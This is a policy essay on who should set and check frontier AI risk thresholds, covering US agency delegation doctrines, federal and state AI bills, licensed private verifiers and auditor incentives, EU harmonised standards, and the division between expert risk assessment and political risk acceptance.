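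Agencies are also slower than their supporters usually suggest. American rule-making takes between several months and several years from first notice to final rule. Economically significant rules also need a White House review, which typically adds several months. A two-year process could leave a compute threshold eight times too high, based on Ho and colleagues' central estimate. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule on chip exports in October 2023. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set deadlines by statute. But every shortcut reduces the openness that made the agency a good choice.

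A badly placed threshold does less harm when the law requires less of developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which reviews the laws of California, New York and Illinois, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. But, as with OpenAI's decision on Astra, a developer that only has to publish and follow its own framework chooses most of the criteria it will be judged by.

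### How much Congress can delegate

The U.S. Supreme Court made it harder for federal agencies to fill gaps in a statute when it ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Under *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. They now follow an agency's reading only as far as it persuades them.

*Legal Considerations* explains the difference with a case about electric motors. A federal law regulated "small electric motors" but did not make clear how powerful a small motor could be. In 2010 the Department of Energy included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful. In 2011 the court ruled for the department because the law was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. Today a court might instead decide for itself which definition fits the statute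 better. The same could happen if Congress regulated "frontier models" in general terms and an agency set a compute threshold that Congress hadn't asked for.

Congress can avoid most of this trouble by explicitly authorizing an agency to define the term and update the definition. In her dissent in *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan warned that courts would play a commanding role in deciding which rules constrain AI. *Legal Considerations* argues she probably overstated this, because the ruling leaves explicit grants of power intact. But Congress has to foresee what the agency will need. If a law lets an agency adjust only a training-compute threshold, the agency can't switch to test scores when a new method makes training compute a poor guide.

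A very broad grant of authority also runs into the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets the Commerce Department set and update the "technical conditions" for frontier models. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability threshold to cover a newly invented kind of AI that needs little training compute. The law's wording seems to allow this, but a sceptical court might hold that Congress never clearly authorised this expansion.

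An older rule, the nondelegation doctrine, forbids Congress from handing over its legislative power at all. In practice, Congress only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Some justices want a stricter test, but in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the court kept the existing one by six votes to three when it upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services.

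The FRONTIER Act's threshold provisions should be fairly safe from all three doctrines because they specify which official may change which numbers, in which direction and for what purpose. That precision would also stop the Under Secretary from responding to a small but dangerous model. The doctrines apply to federal agencies, so they would not have stopped California from giving its own agency the powers in SB 1047.

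### Federal action in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The most recent federal threshold comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The threshold is based on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, not on training compute. The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials.

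The order also directed the departments to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), Slaughter and May's interview with American lawyers, reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences or pre-release approval. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short.

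CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration finished the framework in August. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compared this secrecy unfavourably with drug approval and car safety, where nobody accepts secret tests. He added that the government had little to hide yet, and that its early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities could have strategic value. The government has the same good reason as the companies to keep its test questions secret. It is less clear why the public should not know what level of ability counts as dangerous, or who has agreed to be reviewed.

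The government has also acted against particular models without any published threshold. In June 2026, after concerns that users could get round the safety features of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, though limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States. No legislature could have moved so fast, but a developer can't plan for a rule it learns of only when it receives an order. The lawyers whom Slaughter and May interviewed also reported concern that a few officials were making such decisions, perhaps on personal grounds.

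Congress has considered stricter and more open arrangements. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed making developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026, relies on disclosure and outside checks. It divides the rule-setting as follows:

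- Congress would set the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting later training as well as the first run. It would also set the financial thresholds. A "large" developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.
- The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, review them every year, and could raise the compute and financial thresholds.
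- Large developers would choose the risk thresholds in their own frameworks, within those requirements, and pay for an annual audit of whether they had followed them.
- Very large developers, of which there are roughly five according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, would also need a review by a private body with a federal licence.

The bill has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The bill will lapse if the present Congress, which ends in early January, does not pass it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan has been reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed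 to the changes.

Trahan's main change is to the July version's limits on states, which would have barred them from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Her outline of 19 November would let a state law survive if it protects people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Federal law would then set a minimum, and California could presumably keep a lower compute threshold if it adopted one. Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, one covers more models and the other imposes more requirements on each developer.

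*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a 1 December panel whose speakers disagreed about how far states should be able to regulate AI. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wanted one national standard because differing definitions confuse companies and cost small ones the most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought Congress should match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to blocking state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI", but he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

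Schruers's worry about conflicting definitions hardly applies to compute thresholds so far, because California, New York and the federal bill all use 10²⁶. Congress could also draw on the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found many of their safety provisions in the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. A stronger reason for a federal threshold is that a model trained in a state without a law can harm people in every other state.

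The president has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. EPIC argues that a president cannot erase a state's laws by order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The thresholds in the California and New York statutes stand for now.

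The table sets these measures side by side.

| Measure | Who sets the threshold | Who advises | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Parliament and Council: presumption at 10²⁵ | Scientific panel, on individual models; member states' experts, on amendments | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| California SB 53 | Legislature: 10²⁶ | Department of Technology, every year | Legislature |
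| New York RAISE Act | Legislature: 10²⁶ | Office in the Department of Financial Services, through annual reports | Legislature |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Legislature: 10²⁶ and $100 million | Board of Frontier Models, whose approval was required | Government Operations Agency for compute; legislature for cost |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | President: 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models, until Commerce acted | State, Defense and Energy departments; Director of National Intelligence | Department of Commerce |
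| Executive Order 14409 | NSA Director: classified level of cyber capability | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser and other officials | NSA Director |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | Congress: 10²⁶, plus revenue and spending | The public, through comments on proposed rules | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, upwards only; Congress in either direction |

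## Private bodies that write or check rules under public authority

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI developers to undergo review by a federally licensed private body. Governments already share regulatory work with private bodies in many fields, and people have proposed two ways of doing so for AI. In one, private organisations compete to certify developers against outcomes a government has chosen. In the other, a standards organisation writes a technical standard, and the law gives an advantage to companies that follow it.

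### Verifiers with a government licence

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, calls the first arrangement "regulatory markets". Developers must buy oversight from private regulators, and governments license those regulators and hold them accountable for safety. Recent bills call such regulators independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, divide the work like this:

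1. The government decides what outcome it wants in an area such as biological weapons or child safety.
2. Private organisations apply for licences. Each submits a plan to show that it is independent and that its methods suit the risk. Several can hold a licence for the same area.
3. A developer submits to verification by one of them. The IVO designs and runs the tests.
4. The government can revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proves misleading, if it loses its independence, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete.

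Under most current proposals, the developer would choose and pay the independent verification organization (IVO), according to the Institute for Law & AI's August 2026 essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies rather than models, proposes a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025). Developers could opt in to having a private body check that they met a heightened standard of care. Those that met it would get protection from tort claims, which are lawsuits for compensation, when users misuse their models. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could still sue the criminal but would ordinarily have no claim against the developer. The protection would not cover civil rights or consumer protection claims.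 The government could authorise any number of private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

State legislators have mostly considered smaller rewards. A bill in Ohio would presume that a verified developer took reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise. A 2026 Connecticut law sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has only asked officials to study whether an IVO system is feasible, as DLA Piper (2026) reported.

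### The case for competition

Hadfield and her co-author Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argue that governments don't know enough about AI to turn a public demand for safety into workable tests, and that companies lack the authority to decide what risks the public should take. Licensing would let elected governments choose the outcomes and leave the technical work to people who can do it. The United States already regulates stockbrokers this way. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private nonprofit, oversees thousands of brokerage firms, and a federal agency supervises it.

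Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation. Its *The Solution to the Preemption vs Patchwork Debate* adds that an IVO would have to keep updating its standards as the technology changed, and that states could recognise each other's certificates, as they do driving licences, so a developer would not need fifty of them. Fathom has a stake in the idea, though it says it takes no money from AI companies or other corporations.

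Another good reason to have several IVOs is that nobody yet knows which tests best predict whether a model will be dangerous. If one agency chose a test for everyone, its mistakes would affect every developer. With several IVOs trying different methods, regulators could compare them and drop the worst. An IVO could also pass safety findings from one developer to another. Ball points out that companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share such information directly.

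This depends on the government being able to tell a good IVO from a bad one. Hadfield and Freedman compare their scheme to rules that set emissions levels or accident rates and let companies decide how to meet them. A regulator can measure emissions every day, but catastrophes are too rare to measure that way.

Suppose two IVOs have each certified ten models. Each model certified by the first has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each one certified by the second has a 1-in-1,000 chance. After ten years, the chance that the second IVO's models have caused no catastrophe is

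0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

So there is a 90% chance that even the careless IVO has a clean record, although its models are a hundred times as dangerous. To revoke the right licence, a government would have to judge the tests themselves, which would take much of the expertise it had hoped to get from IVOs. The problem is smaller for common harms, because a regulator could count the cases if, for example, chatbots often encouraged self-harm.

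Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, fears that governments would lose what expertise they have. In The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, he argues that officials who leave the details to private bodies have less reason to stay in touch with experts and industry, yet only the state can step in when something goes badly wrong. He also objects that these schemes act mostly after the harm is done. A reckless developer could skip certification, release its model and face lawsuits later, and developers who believe they are about to transform the world may not fear lawsuits much.

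Leicht was writing about an early version of a California bill that relied on voluntary certification. A government could answer his second objection by forbidding the release of uncertified models, and Hadfield and Freedman mention requiring verification for market access. But then a developer could no longer ignore an IVO it thought too strict, and who chose the IVO would matter even more.

### When the developer hires the checker

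Suppose a government decides that models open to the public should rarely help with cyberattacks. One IVO certifies models that refuse at least 95% of requests designed to trick them into helping, and another requires only 90%. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% in OpenAI's own test, so it would fail with the first IVO and pass with the second. If OpenAI could choose its IVO, it would have a strong reason to go to the second. The first would lose a customer and might lower its standard to win the next one.

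The Institute for Law & AI considers it a key flaw in the current proposals that independent verification organizations (IVOs) would earn their income from the companies they judge, so high standards could cost them money. Leicht compares them to the credit rating agencies, which gave good ratings to investments backed by very risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The companies that sold those investments generally chose the agency and paid for the rating.

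The pressure could be worse in AI because only about five developers would need a licensed IVO under the FRONTIER Act. An IVO that failed one of them could lose about a fifth of its potential customers for that work.

Defenders can reply that leniency would ruin an IVO's reputation. Fathom's example is Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested consumer products such as lithium batteries and smoke alarms. If a company certified batteries that caught fire, its label would soon be worthless. Insurers and business customers might also prefer developers certified by a strict IVO. These incentives are real, but they work best where failures are frequent and easy to trace. With the catastrophes that most concern legislators, a lenient IVO could do well for years before anyone found out that its checks were weak.

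### Changing who picks and who pays

The mildest remedy is to forbid payment that depends on the audit's result. This stops a client from openly offering a bonus for a pass, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to please the client.

A stronger remedy is for a public agency to collect fees from all developers, pay auditors from the pool and assign them to companies at random or in rotation. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published good evidence for this in 2013, from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of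 the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show that assignment alone would be enough. The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy, because two honest experts may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, whereas a second engineer can measure the same chimney. Few people have the skills to audit the most advanced models, and many of those people have worked for the companies that make them, so an agency might have few auditors to choose from. Assignment would also end the competition for customers that Ball wants, but IVOs could still compete for licences, and the agency could give more work to those whose methods held up best.

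The Institute for Law & AI proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would have to pay claims out of its own capital, so it would have reason to examine the developer carefully and charge more for bad practices. But Hadfield and Freedman point out that insurers can't price AI risks until the law makes clear who is liable for what. An insurer's losses also stop at the policy limit. Few insurers could cover the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and one that covered only the first billion would have little reason to worry about the rest.

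Insurance also conflicts with Ball's plan, which attracts developers by reducing their liability. An insurer doesn't have to pay claims that the law blocks, so those claims give it no reason to be strict. A legislature that wanted both insurance and Ball's plan would have to leave developers with enough liability that insurers still had a reason to be strict.

### What California and Illinois enacted

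California's SB 813 began as a regulatory market but became much weaker. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version in which the Attorney General would have approved private regulators for three years at a time. Developers whose models they certified would have been presumed in court to have taken reasonable care. A later draft, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, would have created a state commission to write minimum standards based on California law and advanced standards for systems that do substantially better. The legislature dropped the presumption and the commission before Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

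The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs and how they can lose that status. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It can act against an IVO for conflicts of interest, false statements, poor security or failure to follow appropriate standards. A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

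No developer has to hire an IVO. The state will vouch for the competence of certain auditors, but the statute doesn't say what level of safety they should look for. In a lawsuit, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This reduces the danger of a lenient IVO handing out legal protection, but it also gives developers little reason to seek a certificate, so few may take part.

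Newsom signed a companion bill on the same day. Its final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who sells or conducts audits of AI systems' compliance with state law to be on a public registry from January 2029. Auditors may not check their own work or audit a company in which they have a financial interest. They may not assign anyone who worked for the company on the audited matter in the previous 12 months. They must also disclose what they could not examine. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to fix the violation. Complaints against licensed accountants go to the state's accountancy board.

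An early draft of the law would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only forbids the individuals doing the audit to seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at an AI developer can apply as soon as the audit ends.

Illinois is the only state that requires large AI developers to be audited. The requirement is part of SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law covers roughly the same developers as California's SB 53, but neither California's nor New York's frontier law requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own only if the federal law requires audits at least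 as strict.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably needed for the work, but the developer may require it to read the material on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get the redacted copy.

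In Illinois, the developer still picks and pays its auditor. The state doesn't license auditors, so it has no licence to revoke if one proves careless. The law does make large developers share the state's cost of administering it, and the legislature could extend that system to pay for audits.

| | What the check is against | Who designs the check | Who picks and pays the checker | Who can remove the checker |
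|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's regulatory markets | Outcomes set by government | Licensed IVOs | Usually the developer | Government |
| Ball's framework | A heightened standard of care | Competing private bodies | The developer, if it opts in | Government |
| California SB 813 | No outcome set in the statute | The IVO, using methods it proposed to the state | The developer, if it wants an audit | Government Operations Agency |
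| California AB 1405 | State law | The auditor, following industry standards where they exist | The audited company | Government Operations Agency, except for licensed accountants |
| Illinois SB 315 | The statute and the developer's own framework | The auditor, following general auditing standards | The developer | Nobody named in the statute |

### Auditing a company against its own policy

An Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. As in California, the developer must publish and follow a framework, but it chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself.

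When an auditor checks developers against their own frameworks, the developer that promised more can get the worse report. For example, two developers might have equally capable models, neither with extra safeguards. The first developer's framework requires those safeguards once a model passes half of a set of hacking tests, while the second's requires them only once a model can break into well-defended systems without help. Both models pass 60% of the tests, and neither can break into such systems. The auditor must report that the first developer has departed from its framework and can report that the second has complied, although both models pose the same danger to the public. After a few such reports, a developer might well decide to promise less.

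This kind of audit can still catch a developer that skips its tests, ignores the results or misleads the public about them. In Illinois, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework, and an audit report would be good evidence. The work also suits auditors, who are good at comparing records with a written commitment.

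Judging whether the commitment was good enough requires a public standard that applies to both companies. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks would supply part of that standard. Illinois and California rely on others to write the standards. Illinois only requires developers to explain how they take national and international standards and industry best practice into account. California's AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

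### Harmonised standards in Europe

In the European Union, the job of writing detailed rules for AI falls mostly to standards organisations. The AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or medical diagnosis. For instance, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy and security, and a technical standard can turn that requirement into procedures and tests.

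The European Commission starts the process by requesting a standard. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. National bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR send experts, many of whom work for companies. Consumer groups and trade unions can join the discussions, but only the national bodies vote.

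Each draft goes out for public comment, and the committee revises it. Once the national bodies have approved the text, the Commission checks it against the request. If the Commission publishes a reference to the text in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a developer who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A developer can ignore the standard but must then show in some other way that it meets them. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" instead.

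Under this arrangement, elected legislators decide first and the Commission makes the final decision. It also makes it harder for developers to find a lenient certifier. Developers of most high-risk systems assess themselves, but where the law requires an outside check, the developer usually chooses and pays the certifier. Because all certifiers can work from the same text, they have less freedom to compete for clients by applying looser requirements.

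The companies' influence comes earlier, when the committee writes that text. Drafting takes years of unpaid meetings, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one or a consumer group. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about toy safety that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. Before the ruling, people generally had to buy them.

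Europe's experience also weakens the claim that private bodies are fast. The Commission first wanted the AI standards by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. In October 2025, a draft on quality management became the first to reach public comment. CEN and CENELEC then aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. To save time, they let drafts approved at the comment stage skip the final vote, and they asked small groups of experts to finish the most delayed texts. Standards organisations are slow partly because they seek agreement among many parties, and these shortcuts reduced the number of people with a say. Competing IVOs would not need to agree with one another and could probably move faster, but each would apply its own standard.

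The Commission's request also doesn't cover general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. Their developers can rely on the EU's code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Even for high-risk systems, the engineers who write a standard can't settle every question on technical grounds. The AI Act requires developers to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". A standards committee can specify how to estimate that risk and record the decision. If it also specified how much risk was acceptable, it would be making the kind of choice Hadfield and Freedman want elected governments to make.

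## Which decisions call for experts and which for representatives

American regulators had to separate technical questions from political ones long before AI. In the 1970s, evidence grew that many chemicals might cause cancer, and federal agencies had to decide how much exposure to allow. Their decisions on substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde caused bitter disputes, and some critics wanted to take the scientific work away from the agencies. Congress asked for a study. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), gave what became the standard account of which parts of such a decision are scientific. (The Council is the working arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government.)

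### Assessing a risk and deciding what to accept

The report distinguishes risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For a chemical, it has up to four steps:

1. Hazard identification: can the substance cause the harm at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the probability of harm change with the dose?
3. Exposure assessment: how much of the substance do people take in, and how many people?
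4. Risk characterisation: what do these findings imply about the total harm, and how uncertain is the answer?

In risk management, regulators compare the possible rules and choose one, considering the risk assessment along with engineering, costs and politics. The National Research Council held that this choice necessarily involves value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable and whether the cost of reducing it is reasonable.

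AI has rough counterparts to each step. Testers can ask whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, how much it would raise the chance of success, and how many people would have both access and a motive. Deciding what the developer must do about the answers is risk management. So is setting a compute threshold, even though the result looks like a technical number.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that a capability threshold also contains a judgement, often unstated, about acceptable risk. If a company requires stronger safeguards once a model passes half of its hacking tests, it has accepted the risk from a model that passes 49% of them.

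### The same facts and two answers

Suppose a legislature must choose between two compute thresholds. Each model above the chosen threshold would cost its developer $5 million a year in tests and safeguards, and experts agree on all the figures.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 40 | 10 |
| Yearly cost | $200 million | $50 million |
| Remaining yearly chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
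| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 5 |

Expected deaths are the chance of the disaster multiplied by the number it would kill. The low threshold costs $150 million more and averts four expected deaths, so each one costs

$150 million ÷ 4 = $37.5 million.

A standard cost-benefit test compares this with the most the government will spend to avert one death. If that limit is $12 million, the four deaths count for $48 million and the legislature should choose the high threshold.

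Another legislature might think that a single disaster that kills 10,000 people is worse than 10,000 separate deaths, because it could wipe out whole communities. If the legislature counts each death in such a disaster as five ordinary deaths, the benefit becomes 4 × 5 × $12 million = $240 million, and it should choose the low threshold. Any weight above about 3.1 would give the same result.

The two legislatures agree about how dangerous the models are but disagree about how to add up harms, so further tests of the models would not bring them together. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recount a similar choice described by Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the numerical analysis of risk. In his example, one person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for one day each, but a society may well consider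 the first case worse.

### The argument for representatives

The case for leaving such choices to representatives has three premises:

1. Experts know more than other people about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.
2. How much risk to accept is a value judgement, and knowing the facts gives experts no special authority over it.
3. Those who make value judgements that bind everyone should answer to the public.

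Experts should estimate the risks of AI, and people who answer to the public should decide which risks to accept. Starr thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with quantifying the risk, and he saw experts in decision-making posts as a sign of autocracy. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have gone beyond estimating risks to deciding which are acceptable, since no public body has agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable. The EU's law keeps the two roles more separate, since its scientific panel gives warnings and the Commission makes the decisions.

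### Value choices inside the estimates

Experts have to make value choices while they estimate a risk, which weakens the first premise. The National Research Council showed this using the example of animal tests. Scientists give rats high doses of a chemical, then fit a curve to the results to predict the effect of the much lower doses that people receive. Several curves may fit equally well. For one chemical, a nitrosamine, three curves put the dose that would cause cancer in one rat in a million at 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a 90-fold difference between the lowest and the highest.

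No practical experiment could show which curve was right. The largest study on record had used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raised the number of tumours by 1%. Choosing the first curve over the third gives the public more protection but costs manufacturers more. A scientist may sincerely regard this choice as scientific, while an official sees it as a decision about how cautious to be. The Council listed 25 points in hazard identification alone at which assessors must make a judgement.

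AI testers face similar choices. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 2 runs out of 10 with ordinary software, and in 6 out of 10 after specialists spend a month improving its tools. If the capability threshold is 5 runs out of 10, somebody must decide which result counts. The answer depends partly on how capable real attackers are, which is a factual question. It also depends on whether it is worse to miss a dangerous model or to burden a safe one. OpenAI made a choice of this kind when it interpreted its definition of Critical cautiously and classified Astra at that level.

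Assessors can also make a value choice without noticing it. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), a review of methods at the US Environmental Protection Agency, found that assessments often left out chemicals that hadn't been studied enough. Those chemicals then carried no weight in the final decision, as if they were safe. The same could happen with AI. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to quantify the harm from biological misuse, so a regulator who added up only the quantified harms would count it as zero.

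An expert's estimate is still more than an opinion. Evidence rules out many answers, and most toxicologists would have rejected some of the curves that fitted the rat data because those curves made no biological sense. But value choices within an assessment can be hard for outsiders to see, and an agency can exploit that by making cautious assumptions about a chemical it wants to ban and lenient ones about a chemical it wants to leave alone.

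In 1983 the National Research Council proposed guidelines to prevent this. Agencies would choose their assumptions in advance, use the same ones for every chemical unless there was good evidence for an exception, and explain their choices in writing. Independent scientists would review the major assessments. In 2009 the Council added that an agency that departs from a standard assumption should show how much this changes the estimate. For AI, a regulator could specify how long testers must spend trying to improve a model's performance, and count the best result. Experts could draft such a rule, but somebody who answers to the public should approve it, because it determines how cautious every later estimate will be.

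The 1983 committee rejected the more drastic idea of moving the assessors into a separate organisation. Congress had tried something close to this in 1970, when it put the scientists who advised the workplace safety agency in another department, partly to protect them from political pressure. The committee compared four agencies with different arrangements and found no clear advantage in any, though it admitted they were hard to compare. Moving scientists doesn't give them better data, and it can make them slower to answer a regulator's questions. A government that sets up an independent institute to test AI models may therefore gain some protection from political pressure, but it will still have to decide which assumptions the institute should use.

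### When the experts disagree

Disagreement among experts is a greater problem for the first premise, and surveys find that experts disagree widely about AI. Even a single team may not be able to give a useful number. Raman and colleagues note that risk estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe may span a very broad plausible range, while a regulator needs a clear line.

In the invented example, all the experts agreed. Suppose instead that some think both probabilities are ten times higher. By their estimate, the low threshold averts 40 deaths a year at $3.75 million each and passes even the standard cost-benefit test. If others think both probabilities are ten times lower, their estimate is 0.4 deaths averted a year at $375 million each, and even the legislature that counts each disaster death as five should reject the threshold. The two legislatures would agree under either estimate,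 so the choice of experts could matter more than the choice of values.

People also disagree about who counts as an expert. Khlaaf and Myers West consider the "existential" risks of AI speculative and think that appeals to these risks have helped weaken safety standards. Many researchers who support compute thresholds consider the same risks the best reason for having thresholds. A panel of people who share Khlaaf and Myers West's view would give the legislature very different numbers from a panel of those researchers.

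Representatives can decide how to act while the experts disagree, but they should not settle the facts themselves, since they know less than either group. For example, they might tell a regulator to use the middle estimate, or to use a more worrying one because a mistake could kill thousands. That choice is a value judgement, and it may be the most important one an AI threshold requires.

### Could acceptable risk be a fact after all?

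The second premise is harder to attack. One could try to infer acceptable risk from the risks people already accept, as Starr did for nuclear power. Khlaaf and Myers West quote his proposal to cap each person's risk of death at about 1 in 10,000 per year, which he considered equivalent to the normal risks of daily life.

Applying this number to AI would still require a value judgement. People accept many everyday risks because they choose the activity and benefit from it, but someone who never uses an AI model could still die in an attack that a model made possible.

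Starr's limit applies to each person's chance of dying, so in a country of 300 million people it would allow up to 30,000 deaths a year. Both thresholds in the example, with one and five expected deaths, easily meet it. The limit doesn't distinguish between deaths that come one at a time and deaths that come all at once, the issue that divided the two legislatures.

Representatives need technical help to make the value judgement well. Few people could say in the abstract whether a chance of 1 in 2,000 is acceptable. They need to know how much reducing it would cost, who would pay, and what benefits the public would lose if developers delayed or abandoned some models. Experts can supply this information without making the decision.

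### Slow or captured representatives

Critics of the third premise point out that legislatures are slow and that companies lobby them. Both complaints are fair, as the history of California's AI bills shows. Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic bodies to set the limits, but they too warn that AI companies influence American decision-makers in ways that government science advisers are not normally free to.

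But expert bodies can be slow too, and an industry can capture them. In 2009 the National Research Council reported that some major risk assessments took more than ten years. The Environmental Protection Agency had been assessing trichloroethylene, a chemical linked to cancer, since the 1980s and did not expect to finish before 2010. Part of the delay came from long arguments over whether the data were good enough to replace a standard assumption. AI experts could have similar arguments about tests.

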